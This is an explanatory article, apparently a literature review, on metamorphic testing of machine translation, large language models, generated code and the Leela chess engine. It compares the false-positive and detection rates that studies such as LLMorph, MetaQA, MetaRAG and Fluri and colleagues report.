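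The method has four steps:

1. Hide one noun or adjective in the source sentence and have BERT, an early language model from Google, suggest other words that fit the gap. Each suggestion gives a follow-up sentence.
2. Translate the source sentence and all the follow-up sentences.
3. Run a parser, a program that analyses grammar, on each translation and count the links of each type between words, such as the link between an adjective and its noun.
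4. Add up the differences between the counts for the source translation and each follow-up translation. If the sum exceeds a threshold, report the pair.

If the source translation has two adjective links and one subject link, and the follow-up translation has one adjective link and two subject links, the distance between them is |2 − 1| + |1 − 2| = 2.

Pinjia He and colleagues tried the method on 200 sentences from CNN's political and business news. For Google Translate, it flagged 92 source sentences, and in 64 of these cases the source translation or the most different follow-up translation contained an error. For Microsoft's Bing translator, the same was true of 70 of 100 flagged sentences. About three in ten flagged sentences were therefore false alarms. Raising the threshold from 4 to 15 increased the share with errors to 86%, but the method flagged fewer sentences.

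The false positives had three main causes. BERT sometimes suggested words that made no sense in context, such as "fact" for "way" in "on the way". The parser made mistakes, and some sentences have several correct translations with different structures, just as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" mean the same thing.

He and colleagues inspected only the flagged sentences, so they could not tell how many errors the method missed. In *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023) also measured how many errors their method missed. They made one follow-up sentence for each of 600 English news sentences, then removed ungrammatical and otherwise unsuitable sentences, which left 175 pairs. Google, Bing and the Chinese service Youdao translated these pairs in February 2023. Two people then judged whether the unchanged words in each pair had received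 different meanings in the two translations.

The researchers compared the structural method with their own, which links each word to its counterparts in the two translations and compares their meanings piece by piece. The totals for the three services are:

| | Comparing structures | Comparing meanings piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 52 | 83 |
| False positives | 77 | 55 |
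| Real violations missed | 46 | 15 |

Comparing structures produced 60% false positives, twice the share in the original study, and missed 47% of the real violations. The share was higher partly because He and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if either translation contained any error, while Xie and colleagues required the two translations to disagree. Comparing meanings reduced the false positives to 40% and the missed violations to 15%.

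Neither figure for missed violations includes consistent errors, which never make two translations disagree. He and colleagues describe a father who used Google Translate to read the ticket rules of Zurich Zoo. According to the translation, children up to 15 got in free, but in the German text this applied only on their birthdays. If the service left out the birthday condition from every variant of the sentence, all the translations would agree and comparing them would not expose the error.

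Xie and colleagues also tested a method with a much weaker relation, that sentences with different meanings must have different translations. The method replaced a word with one of a different meaning and checked that the translation changed. It found none of the 138 real violations in its test pairs. The services always translated the new word differently from the original, so the relation held even when they mistranslated other words. In one pair, a service translated "policies" as insurance policies in one sentence and as government policies in the other.

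### One model, many tasks

A large language model can perform many tasks, depending on its prompt, so *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) provides templates that a tester can turn into relations for different tasks. One template requires the output to stay the same after a harmless change to the text, such as a typing error. Another requires a different output when the change alters the meaning, such as replacing a word with its antonym. For summaries, which can differ in wording, a third template limits the distance between the outputs for the original and changed texts.

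Hyun and colleagues used 13 kinds of change to test Google's PaLM, ChatGPT and Llama 2 on six tasks, including sentiment analysis, summarising and the detection of abusive language. PaLM generally did best. But they did not check by hand how many violations were real errors, so a high violation rate could have come from a poor model or a poor test.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did make that check in a much larger study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They first searched 1,024 papers for relations that researchers had used to test language systems. They found relations in 44 of them, the earliest from 2018, and collected 191 distinct relations for 24 tasks. Most are invariance relations.

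The researchers then built a tool called LLMorph and implemented 36 of the relations for four tasks:

- Question answering: the model reads a passage and answers a question about it, or replies "unknown" if the passage does not contain the answer.
- Inference: the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.
- Sentiment analysis: the model gives a score for how positive a text is.
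- Relation extraction: the model names the relation between two people or things in a text, such as "son".

For each task, Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 source inputs from a standard dataset with labelled answers. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and the open-source model Hermes 2. Each test compared a model's answer to a source input with its answers to one or more follow-up inputs.

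The comparison depended on the task. Inference answers had to match exactly, because there are only three possibilities, and sentiment scores could differ by up to 0.1. For free-text answers, a small language model scored how similar the two answers were in meaning. The tool treated answers as equivalent if their similarity was above 0.8, and as different if it was below 0.4. The researchers chose these limits to reduce false positives, even though this meant missing a quarter of the real errors in a trial sample.

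### Violations and how many were real

On average, 18% of the tests for a relation ended in a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2. The differences between relations were much larger:

| Change to the input | Required effect on the answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Change the capitalisation | None | 10% |
| Add spaces | None | 12% |
| Paraphrase the text | None | 17% |
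| Add keyboard mistakes | None | 21% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% |
| Remove keywords | A different answer | 39% |
| Swap two entities whose relation is one-way | The opposite relation | 80% |

The last relation applies to pairs such as a father and a son. If a model answers "son" and the tester swaps the two names, the answer must become "father". The lowest violation rates, almost 0%, were for two inference relations. One states that if text A implies text B, and B implies text C, then A must not contradict C. This requirement is weak because a model that answers "neither" for A and C also passes. A low violation rate may therefore be due to a weak relation as much as to a good model.

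To find out how many violations were real errors, the researchers drew three at random from each combination of model, task and relation. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. Three of the researchers divided the sample among themselves and judged 62% of the violations to be real errors and 38% to be false positives. The sample gave rare violations the same weight as common ones, so the false positive rate among all violations may differ. *LLMORPH*, a later paper about the tool by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), reports that the rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

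Cho and colleagues conclude that testing language models does not produce substantially more false positives than testing older language systems, but their comparison gives this only limited support. They list the lowest and highest false-positive rates from 15 earlier studies, and in 13 of these the highest rate was 38% or less. However, researchers may be lenient when they judge alarms from their own tools, and the second test of the structural translation method found twice as many false positives as the first. Cho and colleagues also applied some relations to tasks they were not designed for.

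### Kinds of false positive in language

The most common false positives came from faulty changes to the input. A change can go too far, as when the tool misspelled "capital" and produced "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A reader may not recognise the word, so a different answer does not prove an error. A change can also be too small. If the relation requires a different answer but the tool has barely altered the meaning, a correct model gives the same answer and fails the test.

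Other false positives came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, the similarity score often did not match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing, which caused 31% of the false positives for that task. Inference did not have this problem because the tool only had to compare three fixed labels.

Relation extraction is also hard to test because several answers can be correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. A model that answers "son" the first time and "successor" the second has made no mistake, but the tool reports a violation. Such cases made up 24% of the false positives for this task.

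A relation can also be valid for one task but not for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review should not change a "positive" label, but it may reasonably raise a numerical sentiment score, so a test that requires the score to stay the same could report a false error.

A relation could also make no sense for a particular input even when the tool applied it correctly, but the researchers found only one such case in the sample. Most false positives came from applying the relations automatically to ordinary text.

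Hermes 2, one of the models under test, wrote the follow-up texts for 21 of the 36 relations. Cho and colleagues did not formally check the quality of these texts and acknowledge that using a tested model to write them may have biased the results. Hermes 2 gained no obvious advantage, since it had the highest violation rate. Another concern is that the models had probably trained on the public datasets that supplied the source inputs. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes answered badly garbled questions suspiciously well.

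### Running the same test ten times

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a violation may occur by chance. To measure this, Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 tests that had ended in a violation and ran each one nine more times with the same inputs. Counting the first run, 28% of the tests failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and 8% failed only once.

The researchers conclude that most violations recur across runs. But 38% of the violations occurred in at most half of the runs, so the list of failures will differ somewhat from one run of the tests to the next. The experiment left out tests that had passed the first time, some of which might have failed in another run.

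A violation that recurs is not necessarily a real error. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false positives occurred in all ten runs. Of the false positives caused by a faulty change to the input, 46% occurred in all ten, because the model received the same faulty text every time. No false positive caused by an unrecognised "unknown" did so, since the model's wording varied. Repeated runs can therefore help remove false positives that depend on wording, but keeping only the violations that occurred every time would also discard 79% of the real errors.

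### What a violation reveals about the source answer

The datasets contain correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare each relation check with an ordinary check of the source answer. The results fall into four groups, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in 37% of the tests (27% + 10%), and 27% of these tests (10/37) ended in a violation. When the source answer was right, 17% of the tests (11/64) ended in a violation. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers. When a model answers the source input wrongly, it often gives the same wrong answer to the follow-up input, which is a consistent error.

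The chance that the source answer was wrong was about 37% before the test, 48% (10/21) after a violation, and 34% (27/80) after a pass. Passing the test was therefore hardly any reason to trust the answer more.

Even this modest effect almost disappears when one looks at each task separately, using the paper's breakdown by task:

| Task | Tests with a violation | Source answer wrong, all tests | Source answer wrong, tests with a violation |
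|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 25% |
| Inference | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 88% |

The published shares are rounded, so differences of a few percentage points may not be real. The combined figures look better because relation extraction had both the most violations and the most wrong answers, so a violation was more likely to come from a task where nearly every answer counted as wrong anyway. Many of those answers may have been right, because the dataset often lists several correct relations for a pair and the researchers picked one at random as the expected answer.

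A violation can reveal an error that checking the source answer alone would miss, because the follow-up answer may be wrong even when the source answer is right. In an example from the LLMorph paper, GPT-4o received a text stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The prompt included the question of which geological features glaciers form and an instruction to use only the given text. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which was correct because the text did not state that glaciers carve cirques (although they do). After the tool added some spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque".

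Cho and colleagues therefore recommend using relations alongside labelled answers. But some of the 11% of tests in which only the relation failed are false positives, and labels could also have exposed many of the real errors. If a change should not affect the answer, the label for the source input is also correct for the follow-up input, so a tester who has the label can check both answers directly.

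### Newer models and more exact relations

All three models in the study are now old, and Cho and colleagues suggested repeating it with models that reason better, such as OpenAI's o3. Later researchers have tested newer models, but with other relations and tasks, so their results do not show whether the average of 18% has fallen.

In a preliminary test described in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes-or-no questions before and after small changes such as typing errors and synonyms. The share of answers that flipped ranged from a small percentage to more than 30%, depending on the setting.

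*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models with nine kinds of change. Its approach came from CheckList, an earlier set of tests for language systems that includes invariance tests and tests in which the output should move in a known direction. The study started from only 50 chat messages and 50 questions and found various errors.

Some of their examples show how easily a relation for language can go wrong. One question is whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami. To test negation, the researchers replaced "common" with "not uncommon" and required the opposite answer. But the two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a model that correctly answers "no" to both would fail. Another relation changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried", a typing error that produces a different English word.

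One way to avoid changing a text's meaning is to alter its logical form instead of its words. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that consist of several premises and a conclusion, which the model must judge to be true, false or unknown given the premises. Each puzzle also exists as a set of formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". The tool rewrites a formula using a law of logic and translates the result back into English.

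Rewriting a premise as its contrapositive turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The two statements are logically equivalent, so the correct answer stays the same whatever the other premises are. Replacing a word, however, can change the correct answer. "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels", but not if a tester replaces "car" in the premise with the broader term "vehicle". A model that then changes its answer to "unknown" is right, but an invariance relation would count the change as a violation.

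Zhou and colleagues defined 20 types of relation and ran 3,091 pairs of puzzles on six language models. The models often changed their answers, especially when the tool altered the symbols or the conclusion. Giving them worked examples of step-by-step reasoning helped only partly. A check of sampled violations suggested that few were false positives, though the tool can still change the meaning by accident when it translates formulas into English. The method also needs text that a formula can represent faithfully, which excludes many ordinary reading tasks.

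For ordinary text, a tester can instead filter out faulty follow-up inputs. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) did this for small models trained to classify film reviews, news articles and software bug reports. The paper's tool first estimates which words most influence a model's decision. A language model then weakens or removes those words, or adds distracting ones.

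A filter accepts the new text only if the original and the new text imply each other. A separate language model estimates the probability of each implication, and the filter uses the lower one as the score. If the probability is 0.9 that the original implies the new text but 0.3 that the new text implies the original, the score is 0.3. This catches changes that leave something out. A second score measures how much less natural the new text is, because a model that fails on broken English may not have a serious fault.

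The researchers found 2.3 times as many failures that passed the filter with this approach as with simpler ways of choosing changes. Human judges found that a high share of the accepted texts kept the original label, so few faulty inputs seem to get through. The filter still relies on a language model to judge meaning. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scored 0.65, although many readers would call the first review positive and the second negative.

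### Repairing a model and tracking its violations

Terragni, who worked on LLMorph, points out that a violation by a language model, unlike a compiler bug, does not lead developers to a particular line of code. The cause may lie in billions of parameters and in training data that the tester has never seen. Developers who use someone else's model can change the prompt or filter the outputs. If that does not help, someone has to train the model further.

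He and colleagues found 105 sentences that their own small translation model had translated wrongly, and trained it further on correct translations. The model then translated all 105 correctly. It could have memorised them, but its score for overlap with human translations also rose slightly, by 0.13, on a separate set of sentences. People had to write the correct translations for this repair, although the test itself does not need them.

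In 2026, Terragni concluded that relations expose errors, but that the ambiguity of language makes false positives hard to avoid. Terragni recommended that developers start with five to ten relations suited to their own system and monitor the violation rate whenever they change the model or the prompt. A sudden rise in the rate is a warning even if developers do not know which individual violations are real.

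This works best if the rate of false positives stays constant. A new model that phrases its answers more freely could produce more violations without making more errors, because the similarity score would be too low for more of the equivalent answers. A falling violation rate can also mislead, since consistent errors do not count as violations. Developers would still need to check some violations and some passing answers by hand.

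Terragni expects fewer false positives for program code, where a tester can compile and run the output instead of comparing its meaning. Researchers have used metamorphic relations well beyond the four tasks in the LLMorph study. Zheng and colleagues searched the literature up to 30 April 2026 and found 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Of these, 70 test language models or systems built on them and 34 use language models for the testing; 11 are in both groups. The systems tested include code generators, medical coding software, dialogue systems and autonomous agents, and many of the studies check for unfair treatment of particular groups or for invented facts.

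## Judging a single answer by asking related questions

The tests in the previous section estimate how often a language model breaks a relation. Cho and colleagues found an average of 18% over some 560,000 tests. That figure may help a developer compare models, but a user cannot tell from it whether a particular answer is right. Newer methods use relations to judge individual answers by asking related questions about each one, combining the results into a score, and flagging the answer as probably wrong if the score reaches a threshold.

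Each false alarm makes the user doubt a correct answer, and every check requires extra queries. The two most important measures here are recall, the share of wrong answers that the method flags, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

### Restating an answer and its opposite

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, describe a method called MetaQA that needs nothing except the model itself. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a fluent but false statement by a language model.) It has four steps:

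1. The model answers the question in a short sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. It writes several restatements of the answer ("The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball") and several opposites ("The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball").
3. In a separate query for each statement, the model judges whether the statement is true and replies "yes", "no" or "not sure".
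4. A program scores each verdict and takes the average. If the average is 0.5 or more, it flags the answer.

| Verdict | Score for a restatement | Score for an opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

Suppose there are five restatements and five opposites. If the model rejects four restatements and accepts one, the restatements score 4. If it accepts three opposites, rejects one and is unsure about one, the opposites score 3.5. The average is 7.5/10 = 0.75, so MetaQA flags the answer.

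A correct answer scores 0 if the model rewrites and judges it without a mistake. The threshold allows for a few mistakes in those steps.

In one test, a model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, which is a popular myth. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, repeats the question several times and checks whether the new answers support the original one. Most of the new answers repeated the myth, so SelfCheckGPT gave the original a score of only 0.2. When MetaQA prompted the same model for verdicts, the model rejected restatements of its claim and accepted the opposite claim that humans use more than 10%, so MetaQA gave the answer a score of 0.75.

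One of the opposites in this test, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", was faulty because it means the same as the original answer. The model rightly rejected it, but the scoring rule counted the rejection as a sign that the original answer was correct. Yang and colleagues found several such double negations, which can cause both false alarms and missed errors.

### How many wrong answers MetaQA caught

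Yang and colleagues used 1,582 questions from three datasets. TruthfulQA (817 questions) covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs, HotpotQA (610) requires combining several facts, and FreshQA (155) tests current knowledge and includes questions with false premises. The researchers first updated the accepted answers to 238 TruthfulQA questions, because some were outdated and others left out correct replies. Otherwise, they would have counted some right answers as errors.

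They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Questions | Answers that were wrong | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 18% | 74% | 46% | 62% | 22% |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 76% | 58% | 69% | 47% |
| FreshQA | 17% | 60% | 47% | 57% | 24% |

On average over the three datasets, MetaQA had higher precision and recall than SelfCheckGPT for all four models. The gap was wider for recall. On TruthfulQA, MetaQA flagged 55% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, while SelfCheckGPT flagged only 11%, at almost the same precision.

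For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, the percentages imply about 147 wrong answers out of 817. MetaQA flagged about 68 of them, along with 24 correct answers. About 80 of the 726 answers that passed were still wrong, so passing the check reduced the chance of an error from 18% to 11%. That is a useful reduction, and much larger than the fall from 37% to 34% in the reading tasks of the previous section.

The check is also expensive. Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A plain answer from GPT-4o used about 104 tokens, while MetaQA used 1,586, or 15 times as many, and SelfCheckGPT used 1,888. Using more statements per answer improved the results, but each increase helped less, and Yang and colleagues settled on ten as a compromise.

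### Consistent answers that are not accurate

Both methods assume that a model is less consistent when it is wrong. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption on TruthfulQA. They paraphrased each question in four ways, for example by using synonyms or changing the sentence structure, and gave the paraphrases to eight models. They measured how often a model's answers agreed in meaning and how closely they matched the reference answers.

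They concluded that consistency and accuracy do not appear to be correlated. Some of their scores, all out of 100, show how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy by shared words | Accuracy by learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4 | 43 | 48 |
| text-davinci-003 | 54 | 42 | 44 |
| text-davinci-003, choosing among its own answers | 89 | 41 | 46 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 39 | 40 | 43 |
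| StableVicuna-13B, choosing among its own answers | 16 | 44 | 63 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was 13 times as consistent as the small OPT-125M but no more accurate. Raj and colleagues also had each model choose the best of its earlier answers. This made text-davinci-003 much more consistent with hardly any change in accuracy, while StableVicuna became more accurate but less consistent.

The evidence that consistency and accuracy are completely uncorrelated is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Both accuracy scores measure resemblance to a reference answer, and a false sentence can closely resemble a true one. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.41. One measure of consistency, which groups answers by meaning, had a correlation of 0.11 with the first accuracy score but 0.44 with the second. The models are also old, and TruthfulQA is weighted towards errors that appear often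 in training data and that models are likely to repeat.

MetaQA caught nearly half of GPT-4o's errors on the same kind of question, probably because it changes the task from answering a question to judging a statement. A model that repeats a myth in an answer may still reject that myth when asked whether it is true. But the model can also make the same mistake in both tasks, in which case MetaQA misses it.

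*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured how badly repeated errors affect detection. When errors changed each time the model answered, the best detectors ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one up to about 90% of the time. When the model kept repeating an error, every detector did much worse, including those trained on the network's internal activity. The training-free method that had done best on changing errors fell to chance or below. A model's own responses may therefore contain little sign of a firmly learned mistake.

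### Checking claims against documents

Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. These passages can contradict a mistake even if the model repeats it every time. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts MetaQA to such systems.

Their tool splits an answer into single claims and writes restatements and opposites of each. It then asks a language model whether the retrieved passages support each statement. It scores the verdicts as MetaQA does and averages them to get the claim's score. The whole answer gets the score of its worst claim, which is the highest score, because an average across claims could hide a single bad one. For example, if four claims score 0 and a fifth scores 0.9, the average is only 0.18.

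Using the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long answers. If each correct claim independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, an answer with 20 correct claims would have about a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰).

The threshold also needs care. If the passages do not mention a claim, the right verdict on every restatement and opposite is "not sure", and the claim scores exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues say in one place that a claim is flagged if its score exceeds the threshold of 0.5, and in another that it is flagged if its score reaches 0.5. The first rule accepts every claim that the passages do not mention, while the second flags them all. They suggest a lower threshold of 0.3 for sensitive topics, such as whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, but they did not test it.

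The researchers tried the tool on 67 chatbot answers about 23 internal documents at the company Forvia. People had compared the answers with the retrieved passages and labelled 31 answers as hallucinated. The tool had 26 versions, and the researchers ran four of the best ones five times each. The best of these four averaged 96% recall and 92% precision.

These figures are probably too high for new answers, because the researchers chose the best versions using the same 67 answers. Repeating the runs shows that the results do not depend on chance variation in the models' output, but it does not show that they would hold for other documents. The experiment also compared the 26 versions only with one another. A simpler method, checking whether the passages support each original claim, might do as well without restatements or opposites.

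MetaRAG assumes the passages are true. If a manual is out of date, MetaRAG accepts an answer that repeats the manual's error and flags a correct answer that contradicts it. The search may also return the wrong passages. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) proposes testing for such weaknesses by altering the documents, for instance by adding noise, and comparing the system's answers before and after. This comparison isn't possible when checking only one answer against its own passages.

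### Deriving questions from known facts

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, start from facts instead of a model's answer. They collected about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and the public database Wikidata, then used five kinds of logical rule to derive new ones:

| Rule | Known facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Bob Dylan won a Nobel Prize | "Bob Dylan did not win a Nobel Prize" is false |
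| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is not the same person as Haruki Uemura | Uemura is not the same person as Murakami |
| Inverse | Horses are bigger than cats | Cats are smaller than horses |
| Transitivity | Elephants are bigger than horses, and horses are bigger than cats | Elephants are bigger than cats |
| Composition | Dmitry Karbyshev and Louis Bernacchi both served in the First World War | They took part in the same war |

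The tool turns each derived fact into a question with a known answer. The rules have to suit the relation. For example, "bigger than" is transitive, but "parent of" is not.

Li and colleagues put 7,200 such questions to six models and asked them to list the facts behind each answer. Their tool flagged a response if these facts were not similar enough to those in the database. GPT-4 did best, with errors in 24.7% of its responses, and the worst model had errors in 59.8%. The tool counted "I don't know" as acceptable.

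Checking a model's reasons can expose errors that don't show in a yes-or-no answer. Llama 2 correctly answered that Karbyshev and Bernacchi had taken part in the same war, but it supported the answer by stating that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya. The general actually lived from 1880 to 1945. MetaQA would have judged only the short answer, which was right.

Drowzee has a test oracle because the facts and rules supply the correct answers. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version that also has an oracle and adds rules about time. These tools can expose an error that a model repeats on every related question, but only on subjects that the database covers. They are better suited to measuring a model than to judging any given answer a user receives.

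The same is true of *MORTAR* (2024), which alters whole conversations and tests whether a dialogue system still answers as it should. On eight systems, it exposed 51% more bugs per test case than the best method that tests one exchange at a time. This suggests that testing whole conversations reveals additional faults, but it does not measure what share of wrong answers the method catches.

### Comparing programs written from paraphrased requests

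When a language model writes a program, a tester can run the program instead of asking the model about it. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) uses the same relation for every task, so testers don't have to find one for each program. The relation is that requests with the same meaning should produce programs that behave the same way.

One method tests a program that a model has written from a request. The model paraphrases the request several times and writes another program from each paraphrase. The paraphrases change only the description of the task and keep the function's name, its input types and any worked examples. A separate tool generates up to 20 inputs that exercise as much of the original program as possible. The method flags the original program if more than half of the others give a different output from it on at least one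 input.

Wang and Zhu tested GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks. The model solved 140 and got 24 wrong. With five prompts, the method caught 18 of the 24 wrong programs and raised 12 false alarms, so its precision was 60%. Of the 134 programs that passed, 128 were correct, or 96%, compared with 85% before the check. (Wang and Zhu state that rejecting flagged programs raises accuracy to 89%, but that figure is the share of correct verdicts, 146 out of 164.)

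| Version of the method | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts | 58% | 6.5% |
| 5 prompts | 75% | 8.6% |
| 7 prompts | 75% | 11.4% |
| Same prompt 5 times, no paraphrases | 58% | 7.1% |
| 5 prompts, flag if any program differs | 83% | 22.1% |

Paraphrasing caught four more wrong programs than repeating the same request. The experiment had only 24 wrong programs, so this difference could partly be due to chance. Flagging every disagreement caught two more but also flagged more than one in five correct programs.

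One false alarm shows how a paraphrase can change a task. The original request was to remove from a list every number that occurs more than once, which turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. The paraphrases used the phrases remove "repeating" or "duplicate" numbers, which many programmers would take to mean keeping one copy of each. Programs that return 1, 2, 3, 4 then outvote the correct one.

Most of the missed errors occurred when the paraphrases were too similar. One task was to count the n-digit numbers that begin or end with 1. For two digits, ten numbers begin with 1 and nine end with 1, but 11 does both, so the correct count is 18. If every program counted 11 twice, they would all return 19 and the method would accept the original. The paraphrases of this task differed by little more than "total quantity" and "total amount", and all the programs made the same mistake.

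*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), the nearest later result, compares programs that a model writes for the same task. If two independently generated programs disagree on 10% of inputs on average, their average error rate must be at least 5%, because at least one program is wrong whenever they disagree. Checking for any disagreement detected more than two-thirds of the incorrect programs, roughly in line with what Wang and Zhu found. However, the bound does not account for inputs on which both programs give the same wrong output.

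Running the programs makes the comparison exact, but it does not provide a correct output. All the programs come from the same model, so the comparison misses any misunderstanding of the request that they share, just as MetaQA can miss a myth. A worked example that a person included in the request does supply a correct output from outside the model, so a program that fails on it is wrong even if every other program fails in the same way.

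### How the error rate changes the meaning of an alarm

The share of true alarms depends on the check and on how often the model is wrong in the first place. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| Wrong answers | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% | 80 of 620 (13%) |
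| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 of 830 (2%) |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

The check is equally good in every row. With a poor model, a user can usually believe an alarm but should not rely on a pass. With a very good model, almost every alarm is false, and nearly every answer that passes is correct, but nearly every answer would be correct without the check too.

This matters when comparing the published results, because the error rates differed so much:

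| Method | Wrong before the check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Wrong among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, GPT-4o on TruthfulQA | 18% | 46% | 4% | 11% |
| MetaRAG, best version | 46% | 96% | 7% | 3% |
| Metamorphic prompt testing, 5 prompts | 15% | 75% | 9% | 4% |

MetaRAG's 92% precision comes from a sample in which almost half the answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the check otherwise worked equally well, its precision would fall to about 41%.

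A check may not work equally well on a better model. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 was wrong 55% of the time and GPT-4o 28%. The published precision and recall imply that MetaQA flagged 37% of GPT-3.5's correct answers but only 7% of GPT-4o's, presumably because the stronger model also made fewer mistakes when it judged the statements. MetaQA also caught a smaller share of GPT-4o's wrong answers, 58% compared with 73% for GPT-3.5. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to measure the old threshold's results again, using a sample of answers with known verdicts.

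## Chess engines and legal judgments

The studies in the previous section could count the wrong answers a check caught because the correct answers were available. Nobody can grade the moves of a chess engine that plays better than every human, and judges disagree about the right verdict in hard legal cases. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes that people can still find errors in such cases by checking whether two answers can both be right. If an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and a 30% chance in an equivalent one, a beginner may not know which figure is better but can see that at least one is wrong.

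The researchers describe their approach as a form of metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain. They mainly use relations that must always hold, which keeps false positives rare but limits how many errors they can find. They tried the approach on chess, legal decisions and forecasts.

### Four relations for chess

The result of a game shows which engine played better, but not which positions either engine misjudged. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested how Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source engine, scores individual positions. Leela's score estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, and a difference of 0.5 to 25 points.

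They used four relations:

- Mirrored position: White and Black exchange set-ups, and the turn passes to the other colour. The rules treat both colours alike, so the player to move has the same chances as before.
- Rotated board: turning or reflecting the board changes nothing if it has no pawns and neither player can castle. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires a king and a rook on their original squares, but the other moves work the same way in every direction.
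- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result. The turn then passes to the opponent, so a score of 0.3 before the move must become −0.3 after it.
- Recommended move: the score assumes that both players make the best moves, so playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change it. This relation is only approximate, because the result becomes slightly more certain with each move.

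For the rotated boards, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side. For each of the other relations, they used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions that could arise later in the game) before giving each score. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

| Relation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
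|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences were small, but about 180 of the rotated positions (0.09%) showed a serious error. In the most striking examples, rotating or mirroring a position changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

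The rates for different relations are not directly comparable. For each random board, the researchers took the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, but they made only one comparison for each mirrored position. The random boards also look unlike most positions in real games.

### More search and guided search

Leela plays better when it searches more nodes, and it also becomes more consistent. The recommended-move test gave these results:

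| Nodes searched | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
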